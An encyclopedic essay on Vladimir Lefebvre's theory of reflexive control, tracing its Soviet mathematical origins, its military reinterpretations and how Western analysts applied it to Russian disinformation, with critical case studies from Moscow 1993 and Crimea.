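# Vladimir Lefebvre's reflexive control in Western debates on disinformation and information warfare

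## What Lefebvre's theory says

Reflexive control means steering an opponent's decision by supplying the reasons for it, while the opponent seems to choose freely. Vladimir Lefebvre (1936–2020), a Soviet and later American mathematical psychologist, developed the idea in Moscow in the 1960s as a way to express conflict in algebra. Since Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Western analysts have used the term for Russian propaganda and disinformation (false or misleading information spread deliberately to deceive), a use that looks quite different from Lefebvre's.

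Thomas's *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory* (2019), a study for the US military's European Command, lists some twenty Russian uses of reflexive control, from nuclear deterrence to phishing emails. In *Reflexive Control, between legend and reality*, Saíz Lasheras objects that writers on Russian doctrine keep confusing the term with hybrid warfare, a contested Western label for combining military force with non-military means such as propaganda. Reflexive control began as mathematical psychology, and it is not obvious that it has much in common with hybrid warfare.

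### Origins in Soviet defence computing

Lefebvre earned a degree by correspondence from Moscow State University in 1963 while working on military cybernetics (cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, organisms and organisations). Much of this early history comes from *The Soviet Theory of Reflexive Control in Historical and Psychocultural Perspective* (Chotikul, 1986), a report that the US Naval Postgraduate School produced for a military test unit, the C3CM Joint Test Force. Chotikul relied on Lefebvre's own later account for this part.

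In that version, the Soviet defence ministry's First Computer Centre spent the early 1960s looking for ways to optimise decisions, and Lefebvre's colleagues used game theory, the mathematics of choosing well when the outcome also depends on what others choose. They followed the principle of the guaranteed result, which means choosing the course whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule's main appeal is that people can apply it without judging what the enemy is thinking.

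In 1963, Lefebvre proposed a computer system with three units. One would simulate one's own decisions, another would simulate the adversary's, and the third would make the choice. Colleagues objected that a sound decision should not depend on the adversary's decision. Lefebvre replied that the adversary also bases decisions on information about the ground and both armies, and that the other side can tamper with this information. The adversary then chooses what looks like the best option but is actually the best one for the side that tampered with the information.

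In *Second Order Cybernetics in the Soviet Union and the West* (1986), Lefebvre described a wider change in cybernetics in those same years, when the investigator "suddenly turned into the object of investigation". A commander's model of the battlefield now had to include the opposing commander, who was also modelling the battlefield.

Lefebvre emigrated to the United States in 1974 and later worked at the University of California, Irvine.

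### The definition

*Algebra of Conflict*, a booklet that Lefebvre and G. L. Smolyan published in 1968, defines reflexive control as the process of "transferring grounds for making decisions from one opponent to the other", in the English translation that Chotikul quotes. The controlling side supplies premises instead of using open force, and the opponent reasons from them by ordinary logic to a conclusion that the controlling side has chosen in advance.

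This wording doesn't require the premises to be false. A true report would qualify if it were released at the right moment to an opponent whose reaction is predictable. But Lefebvre and Smolyan immediately add that deceit in general, including provocations and disguises, is an achievement of reflexive control. This is in some tension with the strict reading, on which a lie that merely confuses people is not reflexive control unless it leads them to the particular decision the liar wanted. A loose reading would include nearly any trick.

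Lefebvre's 1984 report for an American contractor broadened the concept further to include a "destructive" kind of reflexive control, which paralyses the enemy's decision-making, alongside the "constructive" kind, which produces a decision the controller has chosen. The report also describes conveying "specially prepared information" to a partner or an opponent, wording that Thomas (2004) repeats almost unchanged for Western readers.

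### Nested images

The controlling side needs to understand how the opponent sees things in order to choose which premises to pass on. Lefebvre compared the situation to a room full of crooked mirrors in which someone drops a pencil. Each mirror distorts the fall in its own way and also reflects the distorted falls in all the other mirrors. In *Multi-layer Analysis of IoT-based Systems*, Nardelli and Kühnlenz (2017) quote this passage from Lefebvre's book *The Structure of Awareness* and present the accompanying notation.

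T is the situation itself, Tx is X's picture of it, and Ty is Y's. The last letter always shows whose picture it is, so Txy is Y's picture of X's picture, and Tyx is X's picture of Y's picture.

A whole conflict is then a sum of such terms, and Lefebvre builds the sum by multiplication. If X becomes aware of the situation, multiply T by (1 + x), which gives T + Tx. If Y then becomes aware of everything that exists so far, X's picture included, multiply by (1 + y):

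T(1 + x)(1 + y) = T + Tx + Ty + Txy

Y now has a picture of X's picture, but X has no picture of Y's (the sum has no Tyx term), so Y can exploit this gap.

Lefebvre attached such letters to the situation and also to each side's goals, its doctrine (the rules by which it turns information into a plan) and its decision. The list of methods that Chotikul takes from him follows the same division. One can give the opponent a false view of the situation, a goal, a doctrine or a ready-made decision. The more elaborate methods influence the opponent's picture of one's own picture.

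Lefebvre called the depth of nesting the rank of reflection. In a 1984 interview with Chotikul, he put American society at rank zero, meaning that Americans considered only the situation as they saw it. He put Soviet society at rank one and rising. Chotikul reports no measurement behind these rankings, and it is hard to imagine how anyone could measure the rank of an entire society.

### A worked illustration

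The numbers that follow are an illustration and do not come from Lefebvre.

A defender, Y, has enough troops to guard only one of two places. The north is worth 6 and the south is worth 10, and an attacker who finds a place unguarded takes it. Let p be Y's estimate of the probability that the attack will come in the north. Y's expected loss is 10(1 − p) if it guards the north and 6p if it guards the south. So Y should guard the north only if 10(1 − p) is less than 6p, which happens when p exceeds 0.625.

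The attacker, X, wants to attack in the south. At first the defender thinks attacks in the north and south are equally likely, and guards the south. X therefore stages a feint in the north with trucks and radio traffic.

| What the defender makes of the north | p | Expected loss, guarding north | Expected loss, guarding south | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No activity yet | 0.5 | 5.0 | 3.0 | South |
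| Takes the feint at face value | 0.7 | 3.0 | 4.2 | North |
| Suspects a feint | 0.3 | 7.0 | 1.8 | South |

In the second case, the defender reasons correctly from the evidence, and the attacker enters the south and gains 10. X supplies one premise, and Y does the rest of the reasoning. To choose that premise, X needs Tyx, a fairly exact picture of how the defender sees the situation, because a feint that moved p only to 0.6 would have changed nothing.

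The suspicious defender also has a picture of the attacker's picture of the defender's own picture (Tyxy). This defender takes noise in the north as a sign of an attack in the south, so the feint fails.

An attacker who expects suspicion can exploit it by making the same noise in the north and then attacking there, for a gain of 6. But if the defender trusts the noise, this double bluff sends the attacker to the side that is guarded. That counts against a view that Chotikul attributes to Soviet theorists, that the side with the higher rank of reflection has the advantage. In this example, the side that correctly judges how many layers the other is using has the advantage, and using one layer too many does as much harm as using one too few.

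The feint changes the defender's view of the situation. X could instead have changed the defender's goals, for example by convincing Y that the north is worth 12. The threshold would then drop to 10/22, about 0.45, and Y would guard the north while still putting the chance of an attack there at the original 0.5.

Lefebvre's colleagues would have had an answer to this, which is for the defender to choose at random, guarding the north three times in eight. The defender then loses an average of 6 × 5/8 if the attack comes in the north and 10 × 3/8 if it comes in the south, both of which equal 3.75. No feint can raise this average, because the rule doesn't depend on p. But the rule also ignores good intelligence. A defender who knew for certain that the attack was coming in the south could have guarded the south and lost nothing. Lefebvre's approach works to the extent that real commanders don't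 choose at random but act on their picture of the situation, which an opponent can influence.

Semenov (2017), in a Russian-language study of Lefebvre's life and work, goes further and writes that in simulated conflicts Lefebvre's methods could outplay an adversary who followed classical game theory. No method can outplay the randomising defender described above on average, so either the losing side was following a cruder rule or the payoffs were not what it had assumed. Semenov, who took part in Lefebvre's Moscow seminar, gives no scores to support the claim.

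The contrast with game theory has narrowed since the 1960s. *Reflexion and Control: Mathematical Models*, a later textbook, treats nested images as hierarchies of beliefs within game theory and generalises the standard equilibrium concepts.

### The algebra of conscience

In America, Lefebvre turned from studying how people outwit opponents to studying how they judge themselves. The result was the algebra of conscience, a mathematical model of moral choice that he published in English in 1982. It starts from the question of whether a combination of good and evil, such as a bad means used for a good end, is itself good or evil. The combination is evil in what Lefebvre called the first ethical system and good in the second.

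Schreider (1990), in *Human reflection and two systems of ethical consciousness*, explains the mathematics, in which good is 1 and evil is 0. Combining good and evil works like multiplication in the first system (1 × 0 = 0) and like logical addition in the second (1 + 0 = 1). Separating them works like logical addition in the first system and like multiplication in the second.

Lefebvre derives how people treat opponents from the assumption that they want to think well of themselves. He counts the share of possible cases in which a person's self-image comes out positive. The share is 7/8 if multiplication links the person with the partner and 5/8 if addition does, so everyone prefers multiplication. But multiplication stands for union in the first system and for separation in the second. People in the first system, who refuse to mix good with evil, would therefore seek compromise with an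 adversary, while people in the second, who accept bad means for good ends, would seek confrontation. Lefebvre thought the first system was dominant in the United States and the second in the Soviet Union.

Lefebvre and his wife Victorina tested this on Americans and recent Soviet emigrants. Among other things, they asked whether a doctor should hide a cancer diagnosis to spare the patient, and whether one should give false evidence in court to save an innocent person. Most Americans rejected such mixtures of good and evil, and most of the emigrants accepted them. This fits the theory, but recent emigrants are not a random sample of Soviet citizens, and those who approved of lying to a court may have done so because they distrusted Soviet courts.

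A formula for individual choice comes out of the same algebra:

X₁ = x₁ + (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)x₃

All the quantities run from 0 to 1. *On Successive Approximations To The Choice Problem and Logic* explains what they mean in Lefebvre's papers of the 1990s. X₁ is a person's readiness to choose the "positive pole" of two alternatives, x₁ and x₂ represent the influence of the world on the person, and x₃ is the person's own intention to choose the positive pole. If x₁ is 1, the person is certain to choose the positive pole, whatever they intend. If x₁ and x₂ are both 0, the choice depends only on the person's intention.

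When all three variables are 0.5, X₁ is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.625. (This matches the threshold in the north–south illustration only because that example happens to use the values 6 and 10.) The model predicts that people who must sort things into good and bad without an objective standard will call about 62.5% of them good, rather than half. Schreider reports that experiments with pairs of coloured peas gave this figure, and credits Lefebvre with discovering a "reflexive computer" in the human mind.

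Lefebvre's formula corresponds to a truth table with eight rows, five of them positive, and 5/8 is 0.625. But 56 truth tables on three variables have exactly five positive rows, and all of them yield 0.625 when each variable is set to 1/2, so the figure alone does not justify choosing this one. Lefebvre justifies the choice with axioms about self-knowledge, for example that a person with a correct self-image should rank above a person with a false one. *One Form of Successive Approximation Method and Choice Problem* treats it as an open question whether the model describes a basic structure of behaviour or only summarises some experimental data, and finds Lefebvre's own justification appealing but not entirely sound.

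Lefebvre's later model, the algebra of conscience, has the same basic structure as reflexive control. Both put pictures inside pictures, and in both the inner pictures affect what a person does. In the later model, the nesting mainly concerns conscience: what a person intends, how the person sees that intention, and how the person sees that view. Lefebvre supposed that this happens automatically and without effort, and it need not involve deception. A feint takes deliberate reasoning about someone else's reasoning, so the experiment with peas, whatever it shows, is not evidence that reflexive control works.

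Lefebvre brought the two lines together again after 2000, in what he called reflexive game theory. *Modeling multistage decision processes with Reflexive Game Theory* (2012) describes the procedure, which is to record who in a group is allied or in conflict with whom and how each member pressures the others, and then compute what each will choose. According to Semenov, one purpose was to find out how far an outsider could steer those choices. The theory also makes the strong assumption that no member pursues personal goals at the group's expense.

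### Umpleby's account of the negotiations

The largest claim for Lefebvre's practical influence concerns the algebra of conscience. Stuart Umpleby (2016), in *Vladimir Lefebvre's Theory of Two Systems of Ethical Cognition*, writes that the American and Soviet governments both used the theory "at the highest levels" to prevent misunderstandings during the collapse of the USSR. According to Umpleby, Western negotiators look for points of agreement, while Soviet negotiators issue ultimatums, and the deal becomes whatever nobody has ruled out. Each side behaves honourably by its own standards but looks dishonourable to the other. As an example from outside the Cold War, Umpleby recalls UN Secretary-General Kurt Waldheim announcing in Tehran in 1980 that the Iranians were willing to compromise. A crowd then stoned Waldheim's car, which Umpleby attributes to the Iranians taking the remark as an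 insult.

Umpleby, a management scholar at George Washington University, was reasonably well placed to hear about any use of the theory in arms talks, having organised talks between American and Soviet scientists in the 1980s and invited Lefebvre to join the American team. But the account names no negotiator who used the theory and cites no document from either government. Instead, it reports that Russian academicians told a Moscow meeting in 2000 that the theory had changed their lives, and that managers on a course in Sarajevo in 2004 thought it explained the Balkan war. People evidently found the theory illuminating, but this doesn't show that it guided arms talks.

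Umpleby also calls the theory of the two ethical systems "reflexive control", which can mislead readers. The negotiators in this story use Lefebvre's work to understand each other better. Neither side covertly gives the other reasons to make a decision chosen for it in advance, so even if the story is entirely accurate, it is not a case of reflexive control in the 1968 sense.

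## What the military texts say, and whether Western analysts read Lefebvre correctly

After Lefebvre emigrated in 1974, Soviet and then Russian officers continued to discuss reflexive control in military books and journals. Most kept a definition close to the one from 1968 but used the algebra much less.

### From algebra to checklists

K. V. Tarakanov, whose book *Mathematics and Armed Conflict* appeared in 1974, defined reflexive control in much the same terms as Lefebvre and Smolyan. Colonel-General V. V. Druzhinin of the Soviet General Staff and D. S. Kontorov defined it more loosely. Chotikul reports that they divided it into camouflage, disinformation, demonstration (showing readiness to act) and stimulation (conveying information that makes an adversary act in a predetermined way). Only stimulation matches Lefebvre's definition. The other three are old military practices that may or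 may not lead an enemy to a particular decision.

Major General M. D. Ionov began writing on the subject in the 1970s. According to Thomas (2004), in *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory and the Military*, no Soviet military encyclopedia listed the term at that time, so Ionov wrote about "control of the enemy" instead. In a 1995 article, Ionov sorted the methods into four groups:

- Power pressure, such as ultimatums, weapons tests, limited strikes, and mercy towards an enemy's ally that has stopped fighting.
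- False information about the situation, such as dummy installations or documents "lost" on purpose.
- Interference with the enemy's way of deciding, for example by publishing a distorted doctrine or striking command posts.
- Changes to the time available, for example by attacking unexpectedly, or by passing on information about a similar past conflict so that the enemy decides hastily by analogy.

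The groups on false information and ways of deciding correspond fairly well to what Lefebvre called the situation and the doctrine. Time pressure has no obvious place in his algebra. Power pressure is the main departure from his theory, because Lefebvre and Smolyan had excluded "blatant force". In a second 1995 article, for a naval journal, Ionov counted deliberate cruelty to civilians and prisoners among the harsh forms of pressure. Terror can give an opponent a reason to surrender, but if that is enough to count as reflexive control, the term covers nearly all coercion.

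Ionov also addressed practical problems that the algebra leaves out. The enemy may discover an attempt at reflexive control and respond with one of its own, and better reconnaissance makes discovery more likely. A coalition is harder to steer than a single state because its members think differently and want different things.

Colonel S. Leonenko, writing in an army journal in 1995, stayed closer to Lefebvre and put the nested image into words that an officer can use without any notation. Leonenko used the term "filter" for the concepts, knowledge and experience through which a commander sorts information, and wrote that the main task of reflexive control was to find the filter's weak point. For instance, a commander who trusts intercepted radio messages more than scouts' reports has a weak point that staged radio traffic can exploit.

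Leonenko also assigned each side a degree according to how deeply it reasons about the other. A side has degree 0 if it acts without regard to its opponent's behaviour, degree 1 if it models the opponent but assumes that the opponent is not taking it into account, degree 2 if it allows for an opponent of degree 1, and so on. In the north–south illustration, the defender who takes the trucks and radio traffic at face value has degree 1, the attacker who stages them has degree 2, and the defender who suspects the staging has degree 3. Western experimental economists were developing a very similar scale in the 1990s, now called level-k reasoning.

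A single number is easier to handle than Lefebvre's sums, but it shows only how deeply the participants' pictures are nested, not whose picture contains whose. An attacker who knows that the defender has degree 1 still doesn't know which premise the defender will believe.

In 1997, Colonel S. A. Komov renamed reflexive control the "intellectual" methods of information warfare and listed about a dozen of them, with a line or so on each. Some of Ionov's and Komov's methods fit the 1968 definition well and others hardly at all:

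| Method | Officer | Does it lead the enemy to a chosen decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving a way out of an encirclement | Ionov | Yes: the enemy sees the gap and withdraws through it |
| "Pacification": passing off attack preparations as a planned exercise | Komov | Yes: the enemy decides not to raise its guard |
| Limited strikes that put some forces out of action | Ionov | Not by themselves: they remove options by force |
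| "Overload": sending large amounts of conflicting information | Komov | No: it hampers every decision, as in Lefebvre's "destructive" kind |
| "Pressure": discrediting a government in the eyes of its people | Komov | Only if the public's reaction pushes the government into the intended decision |

"Pressure" is the item on Komov's list that matters most for what came later, because most of what Western writers now call Russian disinformation looks like it. It is also one of the hardest to reconcile with Lefebvre's original definition, because it targets a whole population, whereas Lefebvre's opponent was a commander with a map and a plan.

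The officers still made some use of mathematics. In 1999, the naval captain F. Chausov proposed measuring the risk of reflexive control as the difference between an operation's estimated effectiveness if events go as the commander has planned and the effectiveness the commander can count on whatever the enemy does. In the north–south illustration, the attacker who feints in the north and goes south gains 10 if the feint works and nothing if it fails, so the whole 10 is at risk. The measure is sensible, but it draws more on the principle of the guaranteed result, which Lefebvre had argued against in 1963, than on Lefebvre's algebra.

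### How the idea reached English

Chotikul's 1986 report drew on published literature and interviews with Soviet emigrants, including Lefebvre. Much of it looks for the origins of reflexive control in Russian history and character, such as the swaddling of infants and a supposed national habit of lying. Chotikul admitted that the evidence did not prove these links.

The report is also unclear about the theory's status. Chotikul accepted Lefebvre's word that the Soviet authorities had made the subject top secret, but also wrote that officers' handbooks referred to it quite often. Ionov's difficulty with the missing encyclopedia entry doesn't fit well with either statement.

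Chotikul stretched the concept at least as far as any later writer. In the conclusion, Chotikul describes Soviet research into psychic influence at a distance as a highly developed application of reflexive control, and warns that appearing harmless is probably the theory's main element, so a friendlier Soviet Union should not reassure anyone. By this reasoning, both friendly and hostile behaviour would be evidence of reflexive control.

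Clifford Reid's 1987 chapter in the book *Soviet Strategic Deception* was more disciplined and used only Soviet sources. Reid listed ten mechanisms, starting with giving the opponent a false picture of the situation. Thomas notes that the first seven are essentially principles of deception. The other three might distinguish reflexive control from deception: control of a two-sided conflict by a third party, control of an opponent who is also using reflexive control, and control of an opponent who follows game theory.

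The north–south illustration shows how the last of these could work. A defender who applies the guaranteed result without choosing at random will guard the south, because the worst possible loss is then 6 rather than 10. An attacker who knows the defender follows this rule can predict that choice and take the north without a feint.

Thomas's 2004 article contains two definitions of reflexive control. For Lefebvre's, Thomas cites a manuscript by Vladimir Lepsky, a Russian theorist who edited the journal *Reflexive Processes and Control*. The wording is close to that of the 1968 booklet, so the indirect citation caused little distortion.

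The article gives no source for the much-repeated definition of reflexive control as using "specially prepared information" to incline someone to make a predetermined decision voluntarily. Chotikul had quoted nearly the same words in 1986 and credited them to page 4 of Lefebvre's 1984 report. Without a footnote in the article, writers have credited the definition to different people. Garvin (2017), writing for military leaders, attributes it to Lefebvre, while Kamphuis, a Dutch major, attributes it to Thomas.

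### The charge of misreading

*El Reflexive Control, entre la leyenda y la realidad* (Saíz Lasheras, 2025) argues that reflexive control is a theoretical model akin to game theory, useful for simulating decisions in limited situations. It also argues that Western analysts have grouped the model with unrelated ideas, such as the "Gerasimov doctrine", a supposed Russian plan for combining military force with political, economic and informational pressure. The British analyst Mark Galeotti coined the phrase in 2014, naming it after Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the Russian General Staff. Galeotti apologised for it in 2018, explaining that no such doctrine exists and that most Russian activity of this sort is opportunistic and uncoordinated.

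The "doctrine" has little in common with Lefebvre's theory, even as a description of Russian behaviour. A state can combine many kinds of pressure without modelling how a particular opponent reasons, and reflexive control may need only one well-chosen document left where the enemy will find it.

Saíz Lasheras and the scholars he criticises agree that Russian authors writing about hybrid war do not mention Lefebvre's theory. Katri Pynnöniemi and Minna Jokela, who reported this finding in 2020, were puzzled because the ideas in that debate seemed identical to the definition of reflexive control in Thomas. They suggested that the Russian debate might itself be a form of strategic deception, since leaving out a home-grown theory would make hybrid war look like a foreign invention, but said this would be difficult to prove.

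Saíz Lasheras has three replies. First, he says Thomas's description ignores how complicated reflexive control would be on that scale, though he seems not to know that the description is almost certainly Lefebvre's own. Second, he says Russians discuss the theory in its proper place, alongside game theory and control systems. He argues that it would be useless if applied to whole societies, because tiny initial differences would produce enormous differences in the result. Third, he argues that the simplest explanation is the best one, citing Raymond Garthoff's remark, which Pynnöniemi and Jokela had already quoted, that the Soviets could not risk misleading their own officers merely to mislead foreigners.

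The suggestion of deception is more plausible than Saíz Lasheras makes it sound. Ionov recommended publishing a distorted doctrine, and Major-General A. F. Klimenko wrote in 1997 that Russia's published military doctrine had the property of reflexively controlling the other side. But Russian officers kept discussing reflexive control by name in the journal *Military Thought*, which also carried a detailed overview of Western writing on hybrid warfare. Anyone trying to hide the connection would probably not have left both subjects in the same journal.

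Those articles also pose a problem for Saíz Lasheras's argument. In one of them, from 2008, I. N. Vorobyov and V. A. Kiselev included reflexive control of an enemy's behaviour in the psychological side of information war, along with diplomatic measures to deceive them. So Russian officers took the idea well beyond technical modelling, even though the writers on hybrid war left it out.

His own account of Lefebvre is also shaky. Saíz Lasheras begins with a sound definition, but then explains reflexive control through Boolean formulas, a person's "ethical status" and an automatic inner computer, and recommends *Algebra of Conscience* as the minimum reading. All of this belongs to the algebra of conscience, which doesn't require anyone to pass premises to an opponent. He also says that a thorough knowledge of reflexive control requires Fourier analysis, transfer functions and Markov chains,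 roughly what a control engineering course covers, although Lefebvre's notation for conflict requires little more than multiplying out brackets.

The article is polemical. It calls much of the Western literature conceptual junk and suggests that the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of unskilled people to overrate themselves, may explain why there is so much of it. It also calls the overthrow of Ukraine's president in 2014 a coup, as the Russian government does, a description that Ukraine and most Western governments reject. Whatever the author's politics, anyone can check whether the "Gerasimov doctrine" exists and whether writers on hybrid war cite Lefebvre. There is more reason to be cautious about his judgements on Ukraine.

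### Whether the concept can outgrow its author

Military ideas change as officers use them, so Lefebvre's definition doesn't settle what a Russian officer means by reflexive control. Thomas's 2019 study collects examples from 2002 to 2017 of officers using the term. A. V. Raskin and V. S. Pelyak wrote in 2005 that its objective was to help one's own mission by "adversely affecting the opposing side's decision-making", which omits both the premises and the predetermined decision in Lefebvre's definition. But V. G. Kazakov and A. N. Kiriushin cited Lefebvre by name in 2015 and kept both. A three-volume collection of military terms from 2018 defines reflexive control almost as Lefebvre did, as transmitting to an enemy the "justification" for making a decision.

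Lefebvre also encouraged the military reading. He wrote the 1984 report for an American contractor, spoke to students at the Naval Postgraduate School, and told Chotikul that the United States was vulnerable because of its low rank of reflection. American analysts who treated the theory as a Soviet weapon were following Lefebvre himself, although as a Soviet emigrant advising the Americans during the Cold War, he had some reason to stress the danger.

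Historical work supports each side in part. Rindzeviciute (2019), in *Cold War Cybernetics, Strategy and Managerial Governance*, traces reflexive control to the Soviet decision science of the 1960s and finds that it shares its theory of knowledge with Western strategic thinkers such as Thomas Schelling and Anatol Rapoport. This supports Saíz Lasheras's view that reflexive control is related to game theory, and counts against Thomas's 2019 remark that it is "strictly a Russian concept". But Rindzeviciute also places Lefebvre's work within the Cold War strategy of deception. Her later book, *The Will to Predict* (2023), also counts against seeing reflexive control as a neutral modelling tool. It connects reflexive control with recent Russian deception and contrasts its aim of victory with the ideas of the Moscow philosopher Georgii Shchedrovitskii, who wanted managers to reflect together in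 order to cooperate.

Some scholars want to detach the concept from Russia and use it in general analysis. De Goeij (2023), in *Reflexive Control*, reviews interpretations of the concept and describes decision-makers changing the other side's perceptions of its "utility sets", roughly what it stands to gain or lose from each option. This description fits the attacker who convinces the defender that the north is worth 12 better than it fits the feint, because trucks and radio traffic change what the defender expects to happen, not how much the defender values either place.

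In its looser use, reflexive control includes terror, overload and discrediting a government. Armies did all of these things long before 1963, so finding them in a Russian campaign does not show that anyone in Moscow applied Lefebvre's theory.

### Documented errors and open disputes

Some of the misreadings are clear from the texts. Kamphuis says he reads no Russian and used Thomas's studies instead of the originals. He calls reflexive control an essential part of Russian operational art "as described in the so-called Gerasimov Doctrine", but the passage he quotes from Gerasimov does not mention reflexive control.

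A photo caption in the same article credits Gerasimov with the view that reflexive control is at least as important as conventional firepower. The comparison probably comes from a 1996 conference paper by A. A. Prokhozhev and Major General N. I. Turko, which Thomas quotes. They warned that an opponent's use of reflexive control might be more dangerous than direct armed combat. Thomas summarised this as Turko's belief that reflexive control was more important than firepower in achieving military objectives. If Kamphuis took the comparison from there, the caption presents a warning about what others might do to Russia as a Russian commander's endorsement.

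Thomas too made a mistake in 2019, when he described V. L. Makhnin as writing about the conflict in Ukraine. Makhnin was explaining how to break an adversary's will by moving from cooperation to conflict, a method known as strangling the enemy in a "friendly" embrace. His article appeared in the first issue of *Military Thought* for 2013, before the protests in Kyiv began that November, so the application to Ukraine is Thomas's own.

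Whether Russians still use the term "reflexive control" is disputed. According to Kamphuis, Keir Giles, a researcher on the Russian military, thinks they no longer do, and that "perception management", an American military term for shaping what foreign audiences believe, has partly replaced it. Kamphuis prefers Thomas's view that the two concepts differ, on the grounds that the Soviet one is older. That doesn't answer Giles's point, which is about the words Russians use now. Thomas's 2004 article also called the two close in meaning, though it said the Russian theory seeks to control more than to manage.

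The later evidence about specialists favours Thomas. Chausov was still writing about reflexive control in 2017, and the collection of terms came out a year later. Giles may be right about official language. In 2011, the Russian defence ministry defined information war as including "forcing a State to make decisions in the interests of their opponents". Thomas reads this as a somewhat hidden reference to reflexive control, but the definition does not use the term, and it describes forcing a decision, whereas reflexive control leads someone to make it freely.

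The officers' articles are also mostly recommendations, and they don't show how much of this the Russian armed forces actually do. In 2015, Kazakov and Kiriushin were still proposing that the army set up a dedicated force to study opponents and advise commanders on reflexive control, which suggests they didn't think it had an adequate one.

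## What case studies of Russian operations show

Only actual operations can show whether Russia practises reflexive control and whether it works. A convincing case has to meet four conditions:

1. The planners chose in advance the decision they wanted from the target.
2. They built their message on a model of how the target thinks.
3. The target then made that decision.
4. Evidence shows that the message caused it.

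Planners attempt reflexive control when they choose a decision they want the target to make and tailor a message to that target, even if the message has no effect. They succeed only if the target makes that decision and would not have made it without the message. This is hard for outsiders to show, because the best evidence is usually in the target's records, such as the minutes of the meeting where ministers decided.

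In *Russian reflexive control*, a report for Canada's defence research agency, Giles, Sherr and Seaboyer (2018) ask separately where reflexive control has succeeded and what made it work. Separating these questions helps because a state can get what it wants from an opponent without having steered the opponent, and it can run a well-coordinated campaign without aiming to produce a particular decision.

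### Moscow, 1993

The story that best fits the theory comes from Thomas's 2004 article. In October 1993, opponents of President Boris Yeltsin were occupying the Russian parliament building, with a crowd of supporters outside. According to Thomas, the security services let demonstrators overrun a police communications post, then broadcast a staged conversation on an unused frequency. Two senior Interior Ministry officers discussed storming the building, and one kept repeating that they must get "the Chechen" (Ruslan Khasbulatov, the speaker of parliament), and kill him if necessary. Within minutes, Khasbulatov and the former vice-president, Alexander Rutskoi, told the crowd from the balcony to capture the Ostankino television station, which gave Yeltsin a reason to act against them.

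Thomas says in a footnote that an Interior Ministry lieutenant told him about the plan in Moscow in 1994. He cites no document or second witness, and doesn't say how a lieutenant knew of it. People in the ministry also had an obvious reason to prefer a version in which they outwitted the demonstrators to one in which the demonstrators overran their post.

Even if every detail is true, it's unclear which decision the planners wanted to bring about. Thomas first says the operation was meant to get the occupiers out of the building, but it was followed by a call to attack a television station. The only evidence that the operation caused that call is the timing. Two men who expect soldiers to come and kill them might just as easily surrender or barricade the doors, and a crowd that has just overrun a police post gives its leaders a reason to attack, regardless of what they hear on the radio.

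In Thomas's Cold War example, the Soviet military paraded fake intercontinental missiles before foreign attachés and planted supporting evidence for Western intelligence services to find, hoping that Western scientists would waste years trying to copy the technology. The planners knew what decision they wanted and had a good idea of how attachés report home. But Thomas, who relies on a 1999 Moscow newspaper article, names no scientist who tried to copy the missiles.

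Thomas adds that some Russians think the United States used the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's plan for a missile shield, to lure the Soviet Union into ruinous spending in much the same way. In hindsight, almost any expensive mistake can seem to have been planned by whoever gained from it.

### The seizure of Crimea

In *Russia's Renewed Military Thinking*, a paper for the NATO Defense College, Kasapoglu (2015) describes Russia's "non-linear warfare" as a mixture of two Soviet ideas: the deep operation, in which fast units break through to the enemy's rear, and reflexive control, which hides what those units are doing and why.

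The paper's best evidence concerns a snap exercise that Russia held from 26 February to 7 March 2014, while soldiers without insignia were taking over Crimea. Russian sources said the exercise involved about 150,000 troops and 880 tanks. Kasapoglu writes that the Russian build-up near Ukraine's eastern border forced Kyiv to move units from west to east when it might have sent them towards Crimea.

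This resembles the feint in the north–south illustration. Ukraine did move troops, and fear of an attack in the east is the natural explanation. It is less clear that the threat was a feint, because Russian troops went into eastern Ukraine later that year and guarding against them was sensible. An army of that size would also tie down a weaker neighbour whether or not anyone in Moscow had modelled the neighbour's reasoning.

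Russia's medal for the "liberation" of Crimea dates the start of the campaign to 20 February, two days before Ukraine's president, Viktor Yanukovych, fled Kyiv. This suggests that Moscow planned the seizure early, but it doesn't show which Ukrainian decisions the planners hoped to produce.

Ukraine's failure to fight for Crimea is harder to attribute to reflexive control. Fewer than 10,000 Russian assault troops faced 16,000 Ukrainian military personnel, yet all 190 Ukrainian bases surrendered within three weeks. Kasapoglu's own paper gives plenty of other reasons. Russian agents had penetrated Ukrainian intelligence, Kyiv had ignored a January warning from its General Staff about unusual Russian activity in Crimea, and more than half of the army's main battle tanks were in storage. With these weaknesses, Ukraine might well have lost Crimea even if the Russian soldiers had worn full uniform.

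The missing insignia may have helped Russian forces in Crimea by making Ukrainian commanders unsure whom they were facing. Vladimir Putin insisted that the men were local militia and suggested that they could have bought their uniforms in shops. Showing that this worked as reflexive control would require testimony from commanders who held their fire because they believed him or were unsure, rather than because they had no orders or feared a wider war. Kasapoglu's paper offers no such testimony. It cites Maria Snegovaya's report of two months earlier for the claim that deception gave Russian forces cover, and takes its account of the theory largely from Thomas, so it adds little independent support for that claim or for Thomas's account.

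### Western restraint over Ukraine

*Putin's Information Warfare in Ukraine* (Snegovaya, 2015), a report for the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, makes the most ambitious claim, that Moscow used reflexive control to persuade the United States and its European allies to remain largely passive. As evidence, Snegovaya says that Russia hid troops, concealed its goals, kept up a show of legality, made military threats and flooded the media with its own version of events. These actions match most of the methods on Ionov's list, but the list is so broad that the match is weak evidence of reflexive control.

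Western inaction is a decision that Moscow plausibly wanted, but planners may not have intended the denials to produce it. Snegovaya also suggests that Russia may simply have been following an old KGB routine of denying everything, and that its actions "do not necessarily target any specific objectives". If so, they do not meet the first condition.

The West was not that passive, either. It imposed sanctions, and the German government ignored large German companies that lobbied against them in 2014. But the West did not intervene militarily or, at that stage, send Ukraine lethal arms.

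In explaining this restraint, Snegovaya concedes that Russia's main aim was to persuade the West to do "something its leaders mostly wanted to do in ...". She says the techniques would have failed against leaders determined to stop Russia.

The claim is very hard to test, because reluctant leaders would have stayed out with or without Russian help. Snegovaya cites no Western official who changed position because of a Russian message. The claim could still be true, since exploiting what the target is already inclined to do is a sensible way to practise reflexive control, and someone who has nearly decided may still need persuading.

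Russia's denials that it had troops in Ukraine may not have deceived Western leaders. Snegovaya calls the evidence of the troops overwhelming, and quotes a commentator who thinks Western leaders wanted Putin to keep lying because an open admission would push them towards escalation. If so, the lie served them as well as Russia, by giving them an excuse for a decision they had made for other reasons. For it to count as reflexive control, the lie would have had to give them their reasons for the decision.

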